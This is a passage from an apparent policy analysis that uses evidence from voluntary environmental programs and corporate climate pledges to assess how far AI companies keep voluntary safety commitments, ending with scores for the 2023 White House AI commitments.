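The EPA could not punish members, but Innes and Sam argue that members acted because regulators rewarded them. A firm that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, membership had reduced inspections of a firm's factories by 26 to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. The EPA had officially said that members would get no such relief.

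In the earlier inequality, P is the penalty a firm avoids by keeping its word, which includes losing lighter inspection and facing the possibility of a new law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that clean up voluntarily so that nobody will campaign for regulation.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $50 million to local residents, and a campaign certain to win it would cost them $10 million. If firms voluntarily make cuts worth slightly more than $40 million, the law would add less than $10 million, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The firms have done less than the law would have required, but the residents are slightly better off than if they had fought for it. If the campaign cost only $5 million, the firms would have to make cuts worth more than $45 million to prevent it.

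We would therefore expect firms to cut more where environmental groups are strong. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found this pattern in toxic releases across American states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. Innes and Sam found it among individual firms, whose releases were about 3% lower where membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, was 10% higher. Firms in states with more Sierra Club members were also more likely to join 33/50.

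The evidence on joining is inconsistent, though. A later study by Bi and Khanna, as summarized by Vidovic and Khanna, found that factories in states with more Sierra Club members were less likely to take part. One possible reason is that a strong environmental movement also makes it riskier to promise a cut and fail to deliver.

### When public scrutiny makes free-riding expensive

That risk is central to Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*. In their model, a factory reduces its emissions until removing another pound would cost more than releasing it. Releasing a pound is costly because it brings pressure from regulators and the public. Joining a voluntary program changes this cost in two ways:

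- Regulators inspect members less and the public thinks better of them, while non-members face more pressure. Let b(e) be the pressure that a factory with emissions e avoids on its next pound by joining.
- Members risk accusations of greenwashing, that is, of claiming to be cleaner than they are. Let g(e) be the extra cost of this scrutiny on the next pound.

Joining leads a factory to emit less than it would have as a non-member only if

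g(e) > b(e)

Zhang and Khanna assume that g rises faster than b as emissions grow, because activists target the worst polluters. Members whose emissions are above some threshold therefore cut more than they would have outside the program, while those below it free-ride, emitting more than they would have outside. Members just below the threshold still emit less than before the program began. The smallest polluters increase their emissions, because they get the goodwill and hardly anyone checks on them. More intense scrutiny lowers the threshold, so fewer members can free-ride.

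Zhang and Khanna tested this on 8,670 factories. They found that the factors that predict joining changed most clearly at emissions of about 81,000 pounds a year, and estimated the effect of membership separately above and below that level. Among factories that joined in 1991, those above the threshold emitted 55.3% less than they would have as non-members, and those below it emitted 113.4% more. The average effect was a 24.9% cut.

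A large percentage increase at a small factory may add little to total emissions. If a factory would otherwise have released 20,000 pounds and membership leads it to emit 113.4% more, it adds about 22,700 pounds. A factory that would have released 300,000 pounds and emits 55.3% less cuts emissions by about 166,000 pounds, enough to offset the increases from seven free-riders like the first.

The evidence of free-riding is also fragile. When Zhang and Khanna included factories that joined after 1991, members below the threshold emitted about 17% less than they would have outside the program. Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*, a summary of the 2024 version, makes the more cautious claim that smaller polluters did not cut their pollution and in some cases increased it.

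Zhang and Khanna have no direct measure of scrutiny, such as press coverage or complaints, so they infer it from how much a factory emits. But large polluters may also have had cheaper cuts available. Innes and Sam raise a more basic doubt, having found little evidence that the wider public recognized members. A researcher needed some effort even to get a list of their names. People can't easily shame a firm for breaking a promise they don't know about. Still, local activists and regulators may have known about the promises, and the register let them check.

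Comparing members with non-members can also understate what the program achieved. If regulators moved their inspections from members to non-members, the non-members had a reason to cut emissions too. Zhang and Khanna acknowledge that they cannot measure the program's total effect, because it was national and left no group of American firms unaffected.

### Which cuts firms made, and at what cost

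A factory can reduce its releases by using fewer toxic materials, treating its waste, recycling more or producing less. The EPA preferred that factories use fewer toxic materials, and Bi and Khanna found that factories which adopted techniques to prevent pollution did reduce their releases. But Gamper-Rabindran suggested that some firms may instead have sent more waste to be recycled, which would have lowered their reported releases without making their production cleaner.

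None of these researchers measured what it cost to remove a pound of pollution. Khanna and Damon came closest, finding that membership lowered chemical companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. If that is right, members accepted a cost at first that investors expected to pay off. This fits the view that firms keep profitable promises, but the evidence covers only one industry in the program's first years.

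The cuts also seem to have lasted. Bi and Khanna cite work by Sam and Innes that found lower emissions among members from 1996 to 1998, after the program ended. This may show only that the cuts were cheap to maintain. A factory that has replaced a toxic solvent has little reason to switch back, but a company that pays for a safeguard every day can save money at any time by turning it off.

To test whether firms stopped cutting emissions when further cuts became expensive, researchers would also need to know how much the cuts that firms rejected would have cost. The register lists releases, waste transfers and the methods firms used to prevent pollution, but researchers can't work out costs from these.

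## Responsible Care and Sustainable Slopes: industry codes without penalties

The American chemical industry had written its own code before a government agency set the terms of the 33/50 program. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), adopted the code, called Responsible Care, and required every member to follow it.

The chemical industry had a poor reputation at the time. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. One careless company's accident therefore damaged every company's reputation,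 and none could repair the damage alone. According to Nash, trade associations have policed their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

Overfishing depletes a shared fishery whether or not anyone notices, but a chemical company's pollution damages the industry's shared reputation only if people find out. As King and Lenox point out, a trade association can therefore protect its members by changing what the public thinks instead of reducing pollution.

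### What members promised

Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, ranging from emergency planning to how customers handle chemicals. The codes required companies to manage these areas but set no performance targets. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to keep reducing its waste and releases, but it chose by how much. King and Lenox note that it could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

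Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. No outsider had to check it. The CMA's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox were writing. It had only recently begun to contact members that were making slow progress and offer them help. A CMA board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which also worries AI developers, limited the penalties that the association could impose.

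Supporters think such codes can work without penalties because executives may be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers may come to see pollution as their responsibility, and companies can teach each other cheaper ways to reduce it. Critics expect free-riding and worry that a common code makes good and bad companies look alike, so outsiders no longer know which ones to press for improvements.

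In 1990, 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms were members of Responsible Care. They tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than other firms of the same size in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier firms had more reason to join, because they had more to learn from other members and needed more protection if they were sued or had an accident.

### Whether members cleaned up faster

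King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the same public register of toxic releases as the researchers who studied the 33/50 program. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its line of business, and scored it by the difference:

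relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A firm improves if its average score falls from one year to the next. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved by 0.045 points a year less than comparable non-members. This difference is small on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

This comparison adjusts for firms' size, visibility and past pollution, but members may have differed in ways the data don't capture. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm's record inside and outside the program. This removes differences between firms that stay constant over time, but it relies entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members still improved more slowly, by 0.070 points a year, but with a standard error of 0.040 the result could be due to chance. When King and Lenox compared plants instead of firms, the difference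 almost disappeared. The study therefore provides some evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster, but it doesn't establish that the code made them worse.

A comparison with the years before the code supports this. After 1990, non-members cut their total emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than in the late 1980s, while members sped up their cuts by less than 2 points. The gap remained when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself. It may exist because the code turned public attention toward companies that had not signed it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the code achieved, and the same may be true of the 33/50 program.

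Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a more negative conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset almost four years of that decline.

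Firms may have joined Responsible Care because they were struggling to reduce pollution, which would make the code look less effective than it was, or to advertise cuts they already planned, which would make it look more effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying.

Suppose local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the pollution cuts anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes part of the program, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. By comparing plants like this one with plants whose owners had less reason to join, the researchers could estimate the effect of membership itself. This comparison doesn't work for firms with only one plant, so for the full sample they used other predictors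 of membership, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana in some other way. Dow might apply what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants, which would make the code look better than it was. Or it might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would make the code look harmful. In an earlier version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their predictors were consistent with each other, but such a test can miss a flaw that all the predictors share.

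The estimate also varies between versions. The earlier version, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and only some of its models showed an increase in air pollution, of 7 to 9%. In the unadjusted figures, members' air pollution relative to plant size fell faster than non-members' in the 1990s, by 11.8% a year compared with 2.6%. The conclusion that membership raised pollution therefore depends on the statistical correction for who joined.

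Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite both studies as evidence that voluntary programs can be counterproductive. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's estimate fits that claim, but King and Lenox's results only justify calling the program ineffective. Neither study found that the code made members clean up faster.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, puts the American chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Other researchers cite their work on accidents as evidence that self-regulation can improve members' performance. If they are right, the contrast with pollution supports the claim that firms keep promises that are profitable to keep, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant while routine emissions mostly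 harm its neighbors.

### Adding outside certification

The industry replied that its critics had studied an outdated program. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. Criticism may have helped bring about these changes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program.

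Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end in 2001, so their results apply only to the program before certification. Even with later data, the effect of certification would be hard to isolate because the industry also changed its codes and security rules within a few years.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a site to identify how it affects the environment, set goals, check its progress and correct its failures. An outside auditor certifies that the site's management system meets the standard. But the standard sets no limit on emissions, so a site could list its impacts, choose easy goals and keep careful records without changing how it makes anything. An auditor who mainly checks documents might not notice, or might have no grounds to object.

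*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews the research and finds that ISO 14001 has small benefits. In one of the most sophisticated studies, Potoski and Prakash found that certified sites were out of compliance with regulations for only one week less, on average, than other sites. Their results on toxic releases were hard to interpret and suggested at most a modest improvement. Another study found that companies with environmental management systems performed better, but it relied on the companies' own reports.

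A one-week average could mean that most sites improved slightly, or that a minority improved a lot while the rest adopted only the paperwork. The difference matters for policy because a stricter audit could achieve much more in the second case.

An audit also needs consequences. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. The institute has twice given the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that a code may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. However, the nuclear industry had few companies, and regulation reduced competition between them. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, so the same arrangement might not work as well.

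### Sustainable Slopes

Ski resorts are a useful comparison because their environmental promises range from changing light bulbs to giving up new ski runs. The National Ski Areas Association, the US industry's trade group, founded the Sustainable Slopes program in 2000. Shortly before, the US Forest Service had been revising its plans for national forests, where many large western resorts operate. One proposal for the White River National Forest in Colorado, home to Vail and Aspen, would have prohibited ski areas from expanding. *Is greener whiter?* (Rivera, 2011) describes Sustainable Slopes as one of the industry's strategies for resisting such restrictions.

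Ski areas that joined Sustainable Slopes agreed to review their environmental record, set goals and assess themselves each year. By 2005, 178 had signed up. High Country News' *Ski areas' green image not backed by action* reports that researchers found the program had no outside oversight, specific performance standards or penalties.

Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, studied the first phase of Sustainable Slopes in the western states. To avoid relying on the resorts' own reports, they used 2001 and 2002 scores from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an environmental group. Members scored lower than non-members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ski resorts not so green*, and the researchers concluded that many members were free-riding. The lower scores don't prove that joining made resorts worse, because resorts that hoped to expand had the most to gain from a program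 meant to fend off limits on expansion.

SAM Magazine's *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004) reports the industry's objection that the scores left out much of what resorts do for the environment. The researchers answered that no other independent data existed. The objection has some merit. Trellis' *Ski areas graded environmental practices* describes an edition of the scorecard with 11 criteria, most of which concerned land, wildlife and real estate. Only one covered recycling, saving water, saving energy and reducing pollution, so a resort could halve its electricity use and still score badly if it cleared forest for new runs.

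These measures also have very different effects on a resort's profits. The first three rows of the table draw on SAM Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes*, which includes interviews with environmental managers at Aspen and Vail. The last row is an inference from how resorts earn money.

| Measure | Effect on the resort's finances |
|---|---|
| Replacing 400-watt lights with 32-watt ones | Saves money, with a typical return of 50% |
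| Constructing energy-efficient buildings | Should pay for itself within 10 years |
| Buying or generating renewable energy | Costs money, but helps with marketing |
| Leaving forest and wildlife habitat undeveloped | Gives up new ski terrain and property sales |

New lights cut electricity use by 92%, so they would make sense even for a resort that cared nothing about the environment. Leaving a forest uncut costs a resort more when it faces more competition from its neighbors, because skiers may prefer a resort with new runs. In the earlier inequality, leaving the forest uncut raises both the direct cost D and the risk q that the firm loses its position. The industry was also trying to avoid this restriction when it set up the program, so members had little reason to accept it voluntarily.

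If firms keep only profitable promises, members should save energy and water but continue to expand. The low scores fit this prediction, but members that did nothing would have scored about the same. Researchers need a separate score for each type of action to tell the two possibilities apart.

Some resorts did more than the program asked. Aspen Skiing Company had its operations certified under ISO 14001. Condon (2005), in *Skico [Aspen Skiing Company] puts some punch behind eco-friendly claims*, reports that it passed another outside audit in 2005. It was then the only ski company with the certificate. Its environmental director, Auden Schendler, argued that resorts could pay for renewable energy with savings from efficiency. This suggests that a company whose managers care about a goal may use profitable measures to fund unprofitable ones.

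Vail was meanwhile seeking permission for four wind turbines on its mountain. Its environmental coordinator, Luke Cartin, acknowledged such projects had marketing value but thought mundane work such as recycling made more difference. Customers may therefore reward the measures they can see, which are not necessarily the ones that help most. A costly promise can survive under these conditions, but mainly if customers can see it being kept.

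### Whether the early years are a fair test

Supporters of both programs could argue that researchers judged them too soon. Companies need time to learn from each other, and King and Lenox acknowledge that emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when a factory installs new equipment. Six years of data could miss some of these drops.

Codes can also become stricter. In 2005 the ski association was considering several levels of membership, with the highest open to resorts that won repeated awards, met a green building standard or obtained outside certification. Schendler expected embarrassment to push resorts toward the higher levels. Today more than 200 ski areas take part, and NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes* describes badges and grants for participants.

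Responsible Care, however, did not look more effective with more years of data. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed plants for 12 years after the code began and still found no evidence that it reduced pollution on average.

A program can also look better than it is in its early years, because firms make the easiest cuts first. In 1995 German industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 they had already met most of their targets. But they had promised little more than they were likely to do anyway. Resources reports that the cement industry, the only one with enough historical data for a comparison, had improved its fuel efficiency no faster than in the previous two decades.

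The chemical industry added outside checks to Responsible Care after researchers used a public register to show that members were not improving faster than other firms, so time alone does not explain why the code became stricter. Without that register, the CMA could have kept relying on members' self-reports. Even with it, Responsible Care took 16 years to require certification from every member. If an AI code improved at the same pace, developers would release many generations of models before it required outside verification.

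## Corporate climate pledges and the firms that left them

Responsible Care set no performance targets that a member could be shown to have missed, whereas a corporate climate target usually has a number and a deadline. Announcing a target costs little. Most of the expense comes years later, when energy prices or the government may have changed. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

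### Targets that fell due in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) examines what happened to the emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. It uses companies' answers to environmental surveys by the nonprofit CDP, and covers only targets that ran for more than three years and applied to most of a company's emissions. On average, these targets called for a cut of about 24%.

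The researchers counted a company as having failed to meet its target if it reported a shortfall after the deadline. If the company stopped reporting on an unmet target before the deadline, they classed the target as having disappeared.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

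Finnair, Finland's national airline, belongs to the last group. It did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then it had set two new targets: to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Some companies dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues could work out the results for some of the disappeared targets from companies' disclosed emissions, and 63% of those would have been missed. If that share held for all 320 companies, about 200 of them would have failed without admitting it, more than twice as many as failed openly. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

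Companies in high-emitting industries, where cuts are probably harder to make, more often stopped reporting on their targets. In the energy sector, only two companies openly failed to meet their targets, while about 39% stopped reporting on them. This fits the claim that firms drop costly promises. However, ambitious targets were no more likely to fail than modest ones, which suggests that cost alone doesn't determine which promises firms keep.

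Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals on the environment after these failures. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed an easy target. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved both ratings and media coverage. In terms of the earlier inequality, a company received much of its reward R when it made the promise, and the penalty P for breaking it was close to zero.

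Some of the 61% of companies recorded as meeting their targets may have exaggerated their progress, because CDP relies on what companies report. Many probably promised cuts that they expected to make anyway. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that companies that made climate commitments, especially ambitious ones, tended to have lower emissions to begin with. These companies cut their emissions further after committing, but the effect on the total emissions of listed companies was small.

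FedEx and Kraft Heinz fared worse than most companies that missed their targets. News headlines reported both failures, and in the days around publication the companies' shares returned about 4% and 6% less than expected. Both also faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused the low returns. All three companies whose failures made the news had acknowledged them in their own reports, but only a third of the companies that missed their targets and published a report acknowledged the failure there. If the public punishes only companies that admit a failure, companies have a reason not to disclose it. An AI developer deciding whether to disclose a breach of its safety framework would face the same incentive.

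### The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Some of the world's largest banks made a more demanding promise in April 2021, when they founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Each member's chief executive signed a commitment to align the emissions from the bank's lending and investments with net zero by 2050, according to UNEP FI, the United Nations finance initiative that hosted the alliance. Members had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or sooner. Because the promise covered the emissions of the companies they financed, keeping it could mean turning away profitable borrowers.

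Near its peak, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had 145 members, which held 41% of the world's banking assets. In 2024 its members voted for new guidelines that still required banks to set targets based on limiting global warming to 1.5°C and covering all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors (UNEP FI, *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines*, 2024).

Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the American presidential election. ClimaTalk's *Dropouts* lists the exits that followed: Wells Fargo two weeks later, Citigroup and Bank of America on 31 December, and Morgan Stanley on 2 January. JPMorgan left on 7 January, and five large Canadian banks left soon afterwards.

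The remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025. Targets had previously needed to align with 1.5°C at a minimum, but the new guidance referred to "well below 2ºC, striving for 1.5ºC", according to the campaign group BankTrack. *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* (Furness, 2025) reports that the alliance's chair said the new guidance reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy. The departures continued, with the Dutch bank Triodos announcing its exit on the day of the vote and HSBC, Barclays and UBS later leaving within weeks of one another.

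In August 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance paused its work and asked members whether to replace membership with published guidance. They voted to close it, and it shut down on 3 October (Jessop, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025). Later that month the equivalent alliance for asset managers stopped asking its members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

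### Cost or political pressure

Levy and Kaplan (2025) argue in *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that the banks left more for business reasons than political ones. They interviewed more than 80 executives at financial institutions, activist organizations and oil and gas companies. Fossil fuels were still very profitable, particularly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices. European banks that sharply cut their lending to fossil fuel companies lost that business to other banks and private lenders. Stricter membership rules also annoyed clients, who had to disclose more about their emissions.

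The business a bank loses by refusing to lend to an oil company is the closest parallel in the environmental evidence to an AI race. The bank gives up the interest, and the oil company may borrow elsewhere and drill anyway. The potential losses are large, since carbon-intensive sectors provide more than 60% of the interest that banks earn from non-financial companies, according to research cited by the London School of Economics.

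But most members do not seem to have borne this cost. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) uses European credit records to compare banks with and without net-zero commitments. The committed banks did not reduce credit to the sectors they had targeted or lend more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce emissions. The estimates are precise enough to rule out moderate effects. An earlier version of the paper also found that making a commitment raised a bank's environmental and social rating, so banks got better ratings without changing how they lent.

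*The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) reports that the founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined, while later signings and exits had no significant effect. This suggests that investors at first expected the pledge to cost banks more than they did by 2025. If they had still believed that membership held back profitable lending, the shares of departing banks should have risen.

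The timing also suggests that politics played a part. The six largest American banks left within about a month, although neither the profits from fossil fuels nor the alliance's rules had changed suddenly. Republican officials had been attacking climate investing, and some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. Changemakr Asia reports that none of these banks gave an official reason for leaving. European banks left later, after the alliance had loosened its rules, which suggests that the rules were not the main problem.

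Wells Fargo left the group and dropped its own target, while the other five large American banks left but kept theirs, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. This is some evidence that the five left because they feared an antitrust case, since a bank that objected to the cost would probably have dropped its target too. The evidence is weak because the targets aren't due until 2030 and nobody enforces them, so keeping them costs little for now.

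The most plausible explanation is that political and legal pressure triggered the exits and that the banks had little reason to resist it. Levy and Kaplan's interviews support the second part. They heard that membership had become a liability, as activists accused banks of hypocrisy for lending to oil companies while promising to phase such loans out. In the inequality, R had shrunk or turned negative, and P had changed sign because banks now faced a penalty for keeping the promise, so even a low-cost commitment would fail.

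Each departure also made it harder for the others to stay. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that the shares of those still in the alliance fell around several of the exit dates. They suggest that investors saw staying as more costly once the alliance began to lose credibility. A joint promise by AI developers could break down in the same way, and faster, because there are so few of them.

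### What predicts staying and leaving

*Join In . . . and Drop Out?*, a study of companies that joined and left CDP, tested whether transparency, effort and achievement kept companies in the program. Transparency and effort strongly predicted staying. A company that has published its figures and built a system for collecting them may find it awkward or wasteful to stop. Or it may have done that work because it always meant to stay, in which case making a reluctant company more transparent would have less effect. CDP mainly asks for information, so the result may not apply to a promise to give up revenue.

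Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, built a database of the emissions targets that large American companies published between 2000 and 2024. They found that the targets often mirror government goals and policies, and that some companies base their internal carbon price on existing carbon taxes. This makes it hard to tell which emissions cuts are voluntary, and suggests that a target may lose much of its support when the policy behind it changes.

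Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies were less likely to make commitments in countries with formal national commitments. But the draft national goals that governments announced before the 2015 Paris climate agreement were associated with more company commitments. Companies may promise more while a government is still deciding what to do, and feel less need to once it has acted. These findings need not contradict Aldy and colleagues, who describe what targets contain. That content can follow policy even if fewer companies set targets.

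### How much voluntary programs achieve

Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compared case studies of voluntary environmental programs in the United States, Europe and Japan. Writing in *Resources*, they reported effects ranging from zero to 28%. The effects of energy and climate programs were below 10%, and typically about 5%. The 28% figure is for the 33/50 program, whose effect researchers dispute, and it matches the figure that Coglianese and Nash attribute to Khanna and Damon's study of the chemical industry.

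Morgenstern and Pizer suggest that companies cut toxic chemicals more because the harm is local and can be immediate. Companies also pay for energy, so they already had a reason to save it, and energy programs had less left to achieve.

Penalties made only a modest difference. Danish companies that signed energy agreements got a tax rebate and had to repay all of it if they broke the agreement, yet the estimated savings were only 2 to 8%. Climate Wise, an American program without such a penalty, had little or no effect on fuel use, and any effect vanished within two years. Strong incentives mainly persuaded more companies to join, which can still matter a great deal. If companies are the same size, a program that cuts emissions by 10% at a fifth of them lowers the total by only 2%, while one that cuts emissions by 5% at nearly all of them lowers it by almost 5%.

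Coglianese and Nash also find that most of the programs they review had small effects or none, and that the best ones depended on community pressure and a credible threat of regulation. They stress that governments need to check members' claims. In one American registry of greenhouse gas emissions, participants reported reductions while their emissions were rising. The EPA's flagship program for environmental leaders admitted some sites with more violations and toxic releases than their industry's average.

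Tougher entry rules would have kept such sites out, but they also deter companies from joining. The EPA tried to extend 33/50 with additional requirements and failed. An AI program would have an advantage, because a government could cover most frontier development by persuading a handful of companies. Each company's conduct after joining would then matter more than the number of members.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

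A factory that treats its waste pays for equipment and may charge slightly more, but it seldom loses its customers for good. In the inequality, its direct cost is D, and q, the added risk of losing its position, is close to zero. Even the European banks that lost oil clients remained large. An AI developer that delays a model, however, may fall behind on the product that brings in most of its revenue. If firms abandon environmental promises when much less is at stake, we should expect AI developers to abandon a promise to pause more readily than the environmental record suggests. The comparison with pollution control is fairer for a safeguard such as a classifier, which mainly adds to running costs, as a chimney filter does.

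Banks kept lending to fossil fuel projects even though they risked losing money themselves, partly because the staff who assess climate risk work separately from those who approve loans, and because banks can sell loans on to others. The loans often run for 10 to 25 years, long enough for a shift to clean energy to make the projects worthless, and Levy and Kaplan cite an estimate that investors could lose more than $1 trillion. The banks' example gives some reason to doubt that AI developers will be more careful than a typical polluter, even though the danger they create may also harm them, whereas most pollution harms other people.

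A developer can't sell off the risk of a catastrophe. But the earlier race models suggest that a developer has more reason to support limits on all developers than to hold back alone if a rival's AI could harm it too.

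## The 2023 White House commitments: which promises AI companies kept

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the US government about how they would test, protect and report on their models. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government attached no penalties and set up no system for checking compliance.

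*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the commitments. The table gives the average score for each promise. The White House did not estimate what any promise would cost, so the middle column is a judgment based on what each one requires. "Red-teaming" a model means deliberately attacking it to find dangerous behavior.

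| Promise | Main cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | Engineering and a little computing | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and test results | Staff, and the risk of publishing bad news | 64% |
| Research social harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | Staff and computing | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | Staff, and knowledge that rivals could use | 53% |
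| Red-team models, both internally and with outside experts | Staff, experts' fees and some delay | 35% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer | Staff and computing that could serve paying customers | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Prize money and staff | 34% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | Security staff and slower research | 23% |

None of the commitments requires a company to hold back a model, whatever its tests find. They add to the direct cost D in the earlier inequality but barely affect q, the risk of losing a competitive position. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to pause.

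### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For example, they split the promise on social harms into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

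The 16 companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Similarly, the first factories to join the 33/50 program made the largest cuts. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers were already doing more of what they promised. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the results can't show whether the promises changed anything.

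A low score also does not always mean that a company broke a promise. The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signer's own best model. Some signers, such as Palantir, mostly do not develop models. Wang and colleagues still scored every company on its flagship model, or on the main model it used.

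### Whether the scores follow cost

Cost does not appear to have decided which promises companies kept. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws in their AI, although many technology companies already run such "bug bounties" for ordinary software and extending one to AI costs little. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is also inexpensive.

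The top score is partly due to how the researchers treated companies that had nothing to label. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those got full marks by default. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, higher than for any other promise. Six of those eight help run the coalition behind a common labeling standard, so none of them had to design a system alone.

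What a company gains from a step seems to predict the scores better than what the step costs. The promise to publish information about models is a useful test, because each item takes only a few pages:

- All 16 companies described what their models could do.
- Fifteen listed uses that they prohibit.
- Five published safety evaluations.
- Five published the results of adversarial testing.

Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, and a list of banned uses gives the company a rule to cite when a customer misuses the model. A bad test result might put off customers or attract regulators. But tests also cost money, so some companies may have published no results because they had not run any.

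The scores for sharing information follow a similar pattern. Every company had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a forum for sharing information, but only seven belonged to a forum that the researchers believed passed on sensitive information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

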